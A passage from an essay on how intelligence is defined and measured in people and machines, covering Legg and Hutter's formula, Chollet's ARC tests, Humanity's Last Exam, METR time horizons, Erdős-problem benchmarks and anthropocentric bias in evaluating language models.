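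But Feser's own argument has the same fault. He says computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so however well they perform, they merely simulate intelligence, as stage conjurors simulate magic. Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to do certain things has no reason to accept this. A commenter on his post asks whether, if Feser is right, there is any task computers will never be able to do. If there isn't, nothing a machine achieves could be evidence against his view.

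The sufficiency claim doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. A patient who wants to recover would be just as happy with a cure from a machine that only simulates intelligence. If a machine could find cures that people can't, human thought would not be enough to get people what they want, even if Feser were right that the machine understood nothing.

### A formula with no people in it

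Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that could cover people, dogs, flies and any possible machine. They summarised dozens of expert definitions as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed this mathematically.

In their framework, an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins favour heads, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. Because the rewards define the goal, the agent doesn't need to understand instructions.

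They defined an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
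| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

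Some results are appealing. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess takes a fairly long description and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that only records which actions have worked scores higher, because it can learn a little almost everywhere.

People could do badly on this measure, so it is at least not circular. Legg and Hutter expected people to cope with the simplest environments, but thought they might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the brain is specialised for the human senses. They didn't know, and nobody can calculate people's score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

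### How the choice of language changes the ranking

K(μ) is the length of a program, which depends on the programming language used. Suppose one language describes environment A in 3 bits and environment B in 5, while another needs 5 bits for A and 3 for B. One agent gets the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and another gets the reverse. If the agents do equally well everywhere else, their ranking depends only on A and B.

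| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 2^(−3) = 0.125 | 2^(−5) = 0.03125 |
| Weight of B | 2^(−5) = 0.03125 | 2^(−3) = 0.125 |
| What the agent that masters A earns from them | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| What the agent that masters B earns from them | 0.03125 | 0.125 |

In the first language, the agent that masters A earns four times as much as the other agent, and in the second it earns a quarter as much, even though neither agent has changed.

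Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, so changing the language can lengthen a description by at most the length of the translator. But a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if everyone used simple languages.

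Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer could run, even one that never does anything, there is a programming language in which the agent's score comes arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Such a language is fairly easy to build by changing one rule in an ordinary programming language. If a program starts with ten zeros, the computer runs the rest of it as usual. Otherwise, the computer runs a special environment that gives the full reward forever if the agent's first action is to do nothing, and no reward ever if it does anything else. The new language can still describe everything the old one could, using ten extra digits.

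In one weighting, Leike and Hutter weight each environment by the chance that a random string of binary digits produces it. The chance that ten random binary digits are all zeros is 1 in 1,024, so the special environment gets at least 1,023/1,024 of the weight. An agent that never does anything scores more than 0.999. Any agent that starts by doing something scores less than 0.001, even if it does very well in every other environment.

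An agent would beat its rival in every language if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent has this advantage over another across all the environments a computer could simulate. For every agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish anything different. So every comparison needs weights that someone has to choose.

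Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the rigged language is unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural" for choosing a better one. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they can imitate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to require a short translator to and from an agreed reference language, but the choice of that language would itself need a justification. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

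The choice of language also affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI's initial expectations match the weights, so in a badly chosen language it may expect disaster if it ever departs from some fixed routine. It then sticks to the routine and never discovers that it was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making such an agent explore more eases the problem. But exploration doesn't determine which weights researchers should use to compare two agents.

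Legg and Hutter's formula therefore doesn't give a neutral answer to whether people are more intelligent than machines. People who use it still decide which tasks matter, but they do so by choosing a programming language, which makes the decision harder to notice. If they chose a language because its short programs described familiar things, such as solid objects and simple games, they would bring human interests back into the measure.

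### Tests for any kind of mind

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a usable test from similar ideas. His C-test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but each has a calculated difficulty. To make the calculation possible, he used a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because two series alternate, one going backwards from a and the other going forward two letters at a time.

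The difficulty of a question in an ordinary IQ test depends on how many people get it wrong. In the C-test, difficulty depends on the series itself, so researchers could set a question that no person has ever answered. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people and got sensible results, but Legg and Hutter criticise it because the test-taker only predicts and never acts. Series completion also turned out to be a poor measure of machine intelligence. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a simple program that got ordinary human scores on several IQ tests, though it could do nothing else.

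Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others later proposed a wider project, universal psychometrics, which would measure people, animals, machines and mixed groups on common scales, with many abilities measured and not just one total. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines an ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of tasks, so someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the range.

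In a more recent version, from 2025, Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated thousands of questions from existing AI tests on 18 scales, each for something a question demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Its abilities across the scales help to predict whether it will succeed on a new question, which a single average score predicts badly. Because these predictions can fail, they test the scales without relying on anyone's idea of intelligence. But people wrote the questions and the descriptions of each level, so human interests still determine what the scales cover.

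Hector Zenil of King's College London told Nautilus that his team wanted a test that was "agnostic" about human intelligence. They used a mathematical theory of randomness to describe an ideal system, which would find every pattern in its data and predict everything that isn't random. Then they tested how well AI models could find, continue and generate sequences, and some newer models did worse than older ones.

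This result could mean that companies have improved their models on familiar tests while the underlying ability got worse, or that the test measures something that matters little to the people who use the models. A test that makes no reference to people may leave out what they want a machine for. The amateur with the Erdős problem, for example, wanted a solution, and ChatGPT could help him find one regardless of its score on such a test.

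### Chollet's case for a human frame

François Chollet thinks researchers should stop trying to avoid using people as the measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system's intelligence depends on how much skill it gains across a chosen range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met.

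He separates intelligence from skill because a program can be skilled at one task without being able to learn anything else. With unlimited examples of a game, programmers can store a good move for nearly every situation, and the program will play well. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days. A person who played that well would have learned in a few years, and could probably have learned other games too. Skill at a game is therefore good evidence of a wider ability to learn in people, but it may not be in machines.

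Legg and Hutter had already rejected efficiency as part of the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. This is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but it doesn't address Chollet's main point, which is about experience. Their own measure favours agents that learn quickly from what they observe.

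A fast learner that soon stops improving is a more awkward case for Chollet. Suppose one student gets 60 per cent of diagnoses right after a month of medical training and never improves. Another needs a year to reach 60 per cent, but reaches 95 per cent after five years. The first student reaches a modest level of skill more efficiently, but never reaches the high level that the second does. Which of them counts as more intelligent therefore depends on the level of skill chosen for the comparison. Patients who want the right diagnosis are better served by the second student, despite the slower start.

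Chollet's argument for using people as the measure goes roughly like this:

1. No learner does better than others when every possible problem counts equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows.
2. So a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a particular range of tasks.
3. No range is objectively better than another.
4. At present, the tasks that matter to people are the only range that researchers can meaningfully assess.
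5. So using people as the frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

He doesn't think this makes people special. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved on the African savannah and can also climb Everest or play basketball, but couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. People can very quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at puzzles in two dimensions, weaker in three, and almost helpless in four.

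Chollet also wants a fair comparison to control for what people know at birth. He draws on a theory in developmental psychology that infants already have basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. A test should use only these ideas, so that neither a person nor a machine gets an advantage from having read more. He built the ARC tests, which are puzzles with coloured grids, on this principle.

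Chollet's argument is weak where it moves from needing some range of tasks to needing a human one. "At present" makes this a practical claim, and researchers can already assess some tasks far from ordinary human thinking, such as predicting a protein's shape, because a laboratory can check the answer. His definition also has the problem of languages, since it assumes a fixed computer on which all the programs run and measures a task's difficulty partly by the lengths of programs. The problem is less serious than it is for Legg and Hutter, because he has already limited the tasks, which excludes a strange environment that rewards doing nothing.

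### Choosing human tasks does not make people general

"Human tasks" can mean tasks whose results people want or tasks that suit human minds. Chollet's argument supports measuring machines by the first kind, because people have good reason to judge machines by what people want from them. Puzzles that use only the ideas people are born with are of the second kind. They allow a fair comparison of how quickly people and machines learn something new, but they leave out most of the cases that could refute the sufficiency claim, where people want results their minds are poorly suited to getting.

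Whether a range of tasks is well chosen depends on its purpose. An employer in Paris may sensibly interview all applicants in French. People who grew up in France will do best, and for that job they may well be the best candidates. But they did well because the employer chose their language, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the French are better at languages than everyone else.

It is circular to conclude that people have general intelligence because they do well on human tasks. Chollet avoids this mistake, since he uses people as the measure while saying that they are highly specialised. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to making it, because they call people the only existing example of general intelligence and then build their scale from tests of human abilities. Their scale can measure how far a machine is from an educated adult, but it can't be used to show that an educated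 adult has general intelligence, because they assumed that from the start.

A definition of intelligence suited to testing the sufficiency claim would take its tasks from what people want, including things nobody can do yet, and would not base a pass mark on human performance. Treating a disease, for example, could be scored by the number of patients who survive, with the top score set at the number the best possible treatment could save.

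## How tests built around people shape machine scores

Few tests of intelligence measure an outcome as independent of opinion as the number of patients who survive. Most depend on people to choose the items, which are the separate tasks or questions. People also supply the scale, for example when researchers measure a task by the hours it takes a skilled person. They set the pass mark too, often based on a human baseline, which is the measured result of a specified group of people.

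The choice of tasks alone can make two equal systems look very unequal. Suppose there are 100 tasks. People and a machine both solve 40 of them, only people solve 25, only the machine solves 25, and neither solves the other 10. Each solves 65 in total, but their test scores depend on which tasks the test-maker keeps.

| Tasks kept | Number of tasks | People's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
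| All of them | 100 | 65% | 65% |
| Those that people solve | 65 | 100% | 62% |
| Those that the machine fails | 35 | 71% | 0% |
| Those that people solve and the machine fails | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| Those that people fail | 35 | 0% | 71% |

Every score is correct for the tasks it covers, and a filtered set of tasks can be the right one to use. An employer who wants to know how much of her staff's present work a machine could do should look at the tasks her staff can do. But if people score 100 per cent on those tasks and the machine scores 62 per cent, she would be wrong to conclude that people are better at tasks in general.

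*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that an average score "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks", and proposes also looking at how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. This difficulty curve distinguishes between two machines that both score 65 per cent when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones too.

### Puzzles that people can solve

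Chollet's ARC tests openly use people as a filter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the first two versions, the player works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People spend about 30 seconds on a task from the 2019 version and about 300 seconds on one from the 2025 version.

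The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that machines scored below 20 per cent on the first version until 2024. As machines improved, the foundation made new versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third, calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". A low score at launch therefore partly reflects the designers' success in finding things that machines could not yet do.

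ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, called environments, each with several levels. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation tried each environment on ten members of the public and considered it for the test only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. It sent the other environments back to their designers for changes.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the environments in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people solved each one. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all. The figures for the 25 public environments in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which 145, or about 42 per cent, succeeded. All ten people who tried one environment solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The private environments, which decide the official scores, are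 harder.

The rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because only two out of ten people need to solve an environment for it to pass. If each person had a 15 per cent chance of solving it, the environment would still pass about 46 per cent of the time, although most people would fail it.

The paper reports that 486 participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Staff gave them no instructions for particular games, prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game, and cut them off after 30. The foundation excluded a few people who had rushed through the games with little effort, which shifts the baseline towards what people can do when they try.

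### How a machine's score depends on human play

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares a machine's actions with people's. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it. The credit for the level is

(human actions ÷ machine actions)².

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the machine loses no credit for thinking between actions, however long it takes.

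Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.47.

It completed 80 per cent of the levels and scored 47 per cent.

When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The forum post *momom2's shortform* called the contrast with people's 100 per cent "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The complaint is fair about the human figure, which the rule for keeping environments guarantees, but it doesn't explain the machine's score. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so any level it finishes earns at least 4 per cent of that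 level's credit. To score 0.50 per cent overall, Opus 4.6 must have left nearly all the levels unfinished.

By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves. News reports compared the 99.9 per cent with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the earlier model used the standard setup. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the fairer comparison, and is good evidence that machines became much better at working out unfamiliar games.

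With OpenAI's system, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. The total score can't show Astra's lead because no environment can score above 100 per cent, which Momom2 had also rightly complained about.

The payment scheme may exaggerate Astra's lead. People earned more for solving more games in 90 minutes, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. Pressing keys to see what happened may have been quicker for them than stopping to think. They also had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep notes.

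Even a fair comparison of actions wouldn't show that people and machines solve the games the same way. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that human-like efficiency isn't a definition of good reasoning. A careful player might make extra moves to check a theory that happens to be right. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems outside a test, so ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

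### What a pass shows about the method

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that a system's success on a problem does not show how the system solved it. A general method and one that works only on that test can earn the same score. In early trials of ARC-AGI-3, for example, a program written by researchers at Duke University to help models play raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one environment but left it at 0 on another environment. The high score was poor evidence of how the model would do elsewhere in the test.

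A pass is better evidence of a general method when the problems are new to the machine, so the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 environments private. It had reason to worry about the earlier versions, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard code for colours while solving one of their tasks, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor the code.

### Questions that machines got wrong

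The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts submitted questions from dozens of subjects and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Human reviewers considered a question only if leading AI models had failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The final exam had about 2,500 questions, and the best models at launch scored less than 10 per cent.

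The filter would have produced low scores however much the models knew. It can also distort comparisons between machines. Suppose a second machine also solves 65 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example, and its successes are independent of the first machine's. It would solve about 23 of the 35 tasks that the first machine fails. On a test made of those 35 tasks, the first machine would score 0 and the second about 65 per cent, although the two are equally able.

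Keeping only the questions that machines fail also tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 80 per cent of the others right. It fails 190 of the sound questions and is marked wrong on almost all of the 50 faulty ones. The faulty questions make up 5 per cent of the submissions but about 21 per cent of the questions kept.

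Reviewers can remove some of these, but probably not all. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A machine that answered those questions correctly would therefore lose marks.

The exam is better at showing progress between models. A later model that answers many of the sound questions correctly can do something that the models used for screening couldn't and at least one expert could. But its score doesn't show how it compares with a person, because the exam was released without a measured human score. Even a classicist who wrote one of the questions, about an inscription, would probably fail most of the chemistry questions.

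### Hours of skilled work

A percentage score also stops being informative once a machine gets nearly everything right. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a scale that extends further. It gives models tasks mostly from programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

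Suppose a model succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take people 30 minutes, half of those that take two hours, and 20 per cent of those that take eight hours. Its time horizon is two hours, even though it may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

This is close to the difficulty curve that Dhar and colleagues recommend, but with human time as the measure of difficulty. Different tasks can be hard for people and for machines. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 small multiplications, which would take a person most of a working day, but a simple program can do it instantly. On a test made only of such problems, that program would have a time horizon of many hours. A long horizon on METR's tasks therefore supports a claim about similar technical work, but not about every task that takes people as long.

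The human times are uncertain, partly because METR takes them only from people who succeeded. If two out of five people finish a task in four hours and the other three give up after eight, the recorded time is four hours, though most people would need longer. METR has also timed people on only a few of its longest tasks and estimated the rest. If people really needed twice as long as METR thought on every task, the model in the example would have a horizon of four hours without having improved.

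Errors in the times for the longest tasks matter most for the strongest models, because those tasks determine the length at which these models succeed half the time. A long series of measurements with the same tasks can still show that models are improving, but it is weaker support for the exact number of hours, especially near the top of the scale.

### Which people set the pass mark

METR's work also shows how much a machine's score depends on which skilled people it is compared with. In its 2025 study, METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software and compared their times with the maintainers' times. The contractors were good programmers but didn't know the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long. A machine with a time horizon of 90 minutes by the contractors' times would have one of 5 to 18 minutes by the maintainers' times. The contractors are the better comparison for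 a company deciding whether to hire an outsider or use AI, and the maintainers for one deciding whether to replace its own staff.

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years ago, OpenAI tried an AI system on school mathematics problems about such things as egg sales. The system scored 55 per cent, and a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent. The researchers were delighted. But they had also said that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and by that standard the system was only just over halfway to a full score.

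The score also depends on the level of reliability chosen. The model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only 30 minutes. Half of its attempts at two-hour tasks fail, which may be fine for a programmer who can test the result quickly and try again, but not for someone who can't tell whether the work is right.

ARC Prize changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3 after releasing the test. It had first compared machines with the second-best person on each level, but found that one lucky choice could affect that baseline too much. It switched to the median person and slightly raised the maximum credit a player could earn on a single level. Together, these changes added about half a percentage point to scores, which is too little to explain the rise to 62.7 per cent.

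Companies also choose which tests to publicise. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's benchmark graphs for the November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra covered at least nine tests. His list did not include ARC-AGI-3 or Humanity's Last Exam. A company gains little from publicising a test that its previous model almost completed, and it prefers tests on which its new model does better than its rivals. The tests people hear about therefore tend to be those on which the newest models still score differently.

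### When nobody has the answer

A human score can't serve as a pass mark for tasks that no person can do. In mathematics, a computer can instead check a proof that nobody knew how to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built its earlier benchmark, FrontierMath, from difficult problems whose writers already knew the answers. A perfect score on it would show only that a machine could match results mathematicians had already obtained. On Epoch's newer set, FrontierMath Erdős, a machine can go beyond those results.

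The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A machine has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean and can spend up to $300 on each. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and that four other AI systems solved none.

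When companies announce AI discoveries, they seldom list the failures, so outsiders can't work out the success rate. Outsiders also often don't know how much the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. Reporting every result on a fixed list of problems shows the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom's trial did this, with a fixed budget and no human help. It couldn't rule out that part of a solution was already in the published literature the models had learned from.

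Reports of some other trials also give the number of problems a machine tried. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that attempted Erdős problems and conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The table lists its results alongside those of Astra and OpenAI's October manuscripts.

| System and problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
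|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, mixed problems | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results, by OpenAI's count | About 9% |

The systems can't be ranked by the last column, because they had different problems and budgets. The same system, AlphaProof Nexus, scored more than three times as high on the number sequences as on the Erdős problems. OpenAI's figure also includes partial and unchecked solutions, and the company hasn't released data on which problems its model failed, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes. According to a count relayed in *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, the results include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.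 That would be a success rate of 18 per cent only if OpenAI had tried all 500.

The filters also affect results on open problems. Google DeepMind's researchers tried a simpler system on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. The simpler system solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest, so the complicated parts weren't essential for those problems. But it could only tie or lose, because the researchers had chosen problems that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved.

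Similarly, people always score 0 on a set of open problems, because the set excludes any problem they have already solved. This matches the last row of the 100-task table, where people score 0 although they can do as much as the machine. djbinder (2026) wrote in December, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, that the best AI systems had recently become superhuman at solving open problems. The results since October make this plausible for many kinds of problem, including some that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But counting the open problems that machines have solved doesn't establish that they are superhuman, because the count leaves out everything that people solved first. A fairer contest would give people and machines the same new problems on the same day and count how many each had solved by a deadline.

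FrontierMath Erdős is even harder for machines than the label "open" suggests, because AI systems had already solved several Erdős problems by August 2026, and those couldn't enter the set. In the 100-task example, removing every task that people or the machine had solved would leave 10, and people and the machine would both score 0. Astra could therefore score 3 per cent and still have great mathematical ability. Its score shows that it could solve two of the hand-picked problems for at most $300 each, and that it could not solve the other 66 on those terms.

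Unsolved problems also come with no measure of how hard they are for people. Two of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved had been open for 56 years, but nobody recorded how many hours people had spent on them. Dozens of experts may have struggled with an old problem, or it may have had little attention since Erdős wrote it down.

The sets also reflect what computers can check. AlphaProof Nexus's successes were concentrated in fields where people had already translated many known results into Lean. A machine might be better at some other part of mathematics without this kind of test revealing it. Mathematicians also want more than a checked proof, but on these tests a proof that nobody can learn from earns the same mark as one that opens a new field. In September 2026, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems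 to test AI could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

People still choose the questions, even when they can't answer them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes had until then been on problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were trying to work out what made his problems different. Success on them may not carry over to fields where the hard part is inventing the right concept. A machine could write its own questions, but somebody would have to decide which were worth answering. Otherwise it could raise its score without limit by adding ever larger numbers and proving each sum correct.

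## Errors in judging minds unlike our own

Even a well-designed test leaves its results open to interpretation. A machine may fail because it lacks the ability or because something else got in the way, and one that passes may not do as well outside the test. We interpret other people's results easily because their minds work roughly as ours do. The same habits of judgement can lead us to overestimate or underestimate the abilities of animals and machines.

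Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a system with human qualities without good reason. Anthropocentric bias is judging it by human standards without a reason for applying them, which can lead people to deny its abilities because they aren't human ones. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a monkey baring its teeth is signaling terror. A zoo visitor may make the anthropomorphic mistake of thinking the monkey is happy. A visitor who decided that monkeys are never happy because they don't smile as people do would be making the anthropocentric mistake.

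Both errors affect the sufficiency claim. If people underrate machines, human thought will seem closer to the best possible than it is. If they overrate machines, they may think machines surpass them at work the machines can't do.

### Failures that come from the test

A student who knows her subject can still fail an exam because she panics. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers often overlook this possibility with language models, accepting that a good score doesn't prove competence but treating a bad score as proof that competence is missing. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which can cause failure but aren't part of the ability under test.

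A model sometimes gives a wrong answer because it has too little opportunity to compute. Asking it for an immediate answer is a little like asking a person to do long division without paper. Millière and Rathkopf gave a small model a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few internal steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more steps, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

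Different processes inside a model can also interfere with each other. Researchers have studied small networks that learn to add as on a clock face, where 8 + 7 makes 3. Such a network can develop a method that works for every sum and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with that method. Its accuracy on new sums improves once further training removes the memorised answers.

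A test may also demand some extra skill besides the one it is meant to measure, as an experiment on grammar shows.

### Asking about grammar and measuring it

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and her colleagues asked language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes, and the researchers concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But many people speak grammatically without being able to explain what "grammatically correct" means, and the same might be true of a model.

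Researchers can check this without asking the model anything, because a language model gives a probability to each possible next word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can ask the model which word comes next, or compare the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are".

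The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" a probability of 0.001, and that the other words have the same probabilities in both sentences. The grammatical "Every child has studied" is then 20 times as probable as "Every child have studied".

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied this method to Dentella's sentences, pairing each with one that differed only in the point of grammar being tested. Two GPT-3.5 models from 2022 had done about as well as chance when asked in words whether sentences were grammatical. But they always or nearly always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, except when the sentences nested one clause inside another, as in "The rat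 the cat chased escaped". People judged only 47.1 per cent of those sentences correctly.

The original finding did not hold for newer models. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 exactly the same question people had seen, both models scored higher than the people did. A failure reported in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a model from 2026. The gap between the methods may still matter for weaker systems, since Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) that it was widest in small models.

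The favourable result also calls for caution. Comparing two sentences is easier than judging one alone, and the people in the original experiment had judged one at a time. Dentella's group objected that this applied different standards to people and machines. That objection doesn't apply to the newer models, which answered the same question as the people. But "better than people" here means closer to the researchers' marking, and 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had marked as wrong.

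### Excuses that can fail

Auxiliary factors could excuse any failure, just as Cohen's argument explained every human error as a performance error. Such an excuse is informative only if a further experiment could show that it is false.

Andrew Lampinen carried out an experiment of this kind. Earlier researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Lampinen tested whether this difference explained the gap by putting a few examples in the models' prompts. Continued failure would have counted against that explanation, but the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

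A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. If "abc" changes to "abd", most people think "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". Martha Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb and his colleagues, who had reported the models' original success, replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar list. Models at the time couldn't count reliably without running a program. Letting a model run one would test the reply, because its performance should recover if counting was the only obstacle.

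### Methods that people do not use

People can also deny a machine credit for succeeding because it works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up as the belief that "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds".

Clock arithmetic gives a clear example. Neel Nanda and his colleagues found that a network had learned to represent numbers as angles and combine them using rules from trigonometry, such as

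cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

People don't add hours this way, but the network's method also works for sums that weren't in its training data. If someone says this isn't real addition because people do it differently, they would have to say the same however well the network added.

One could object that human thought is still the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and the models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they want researchers to use these as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that every mind must meet. An unfamiliar method is still a good reason for extra tests, because it may fail where a person's method would not.

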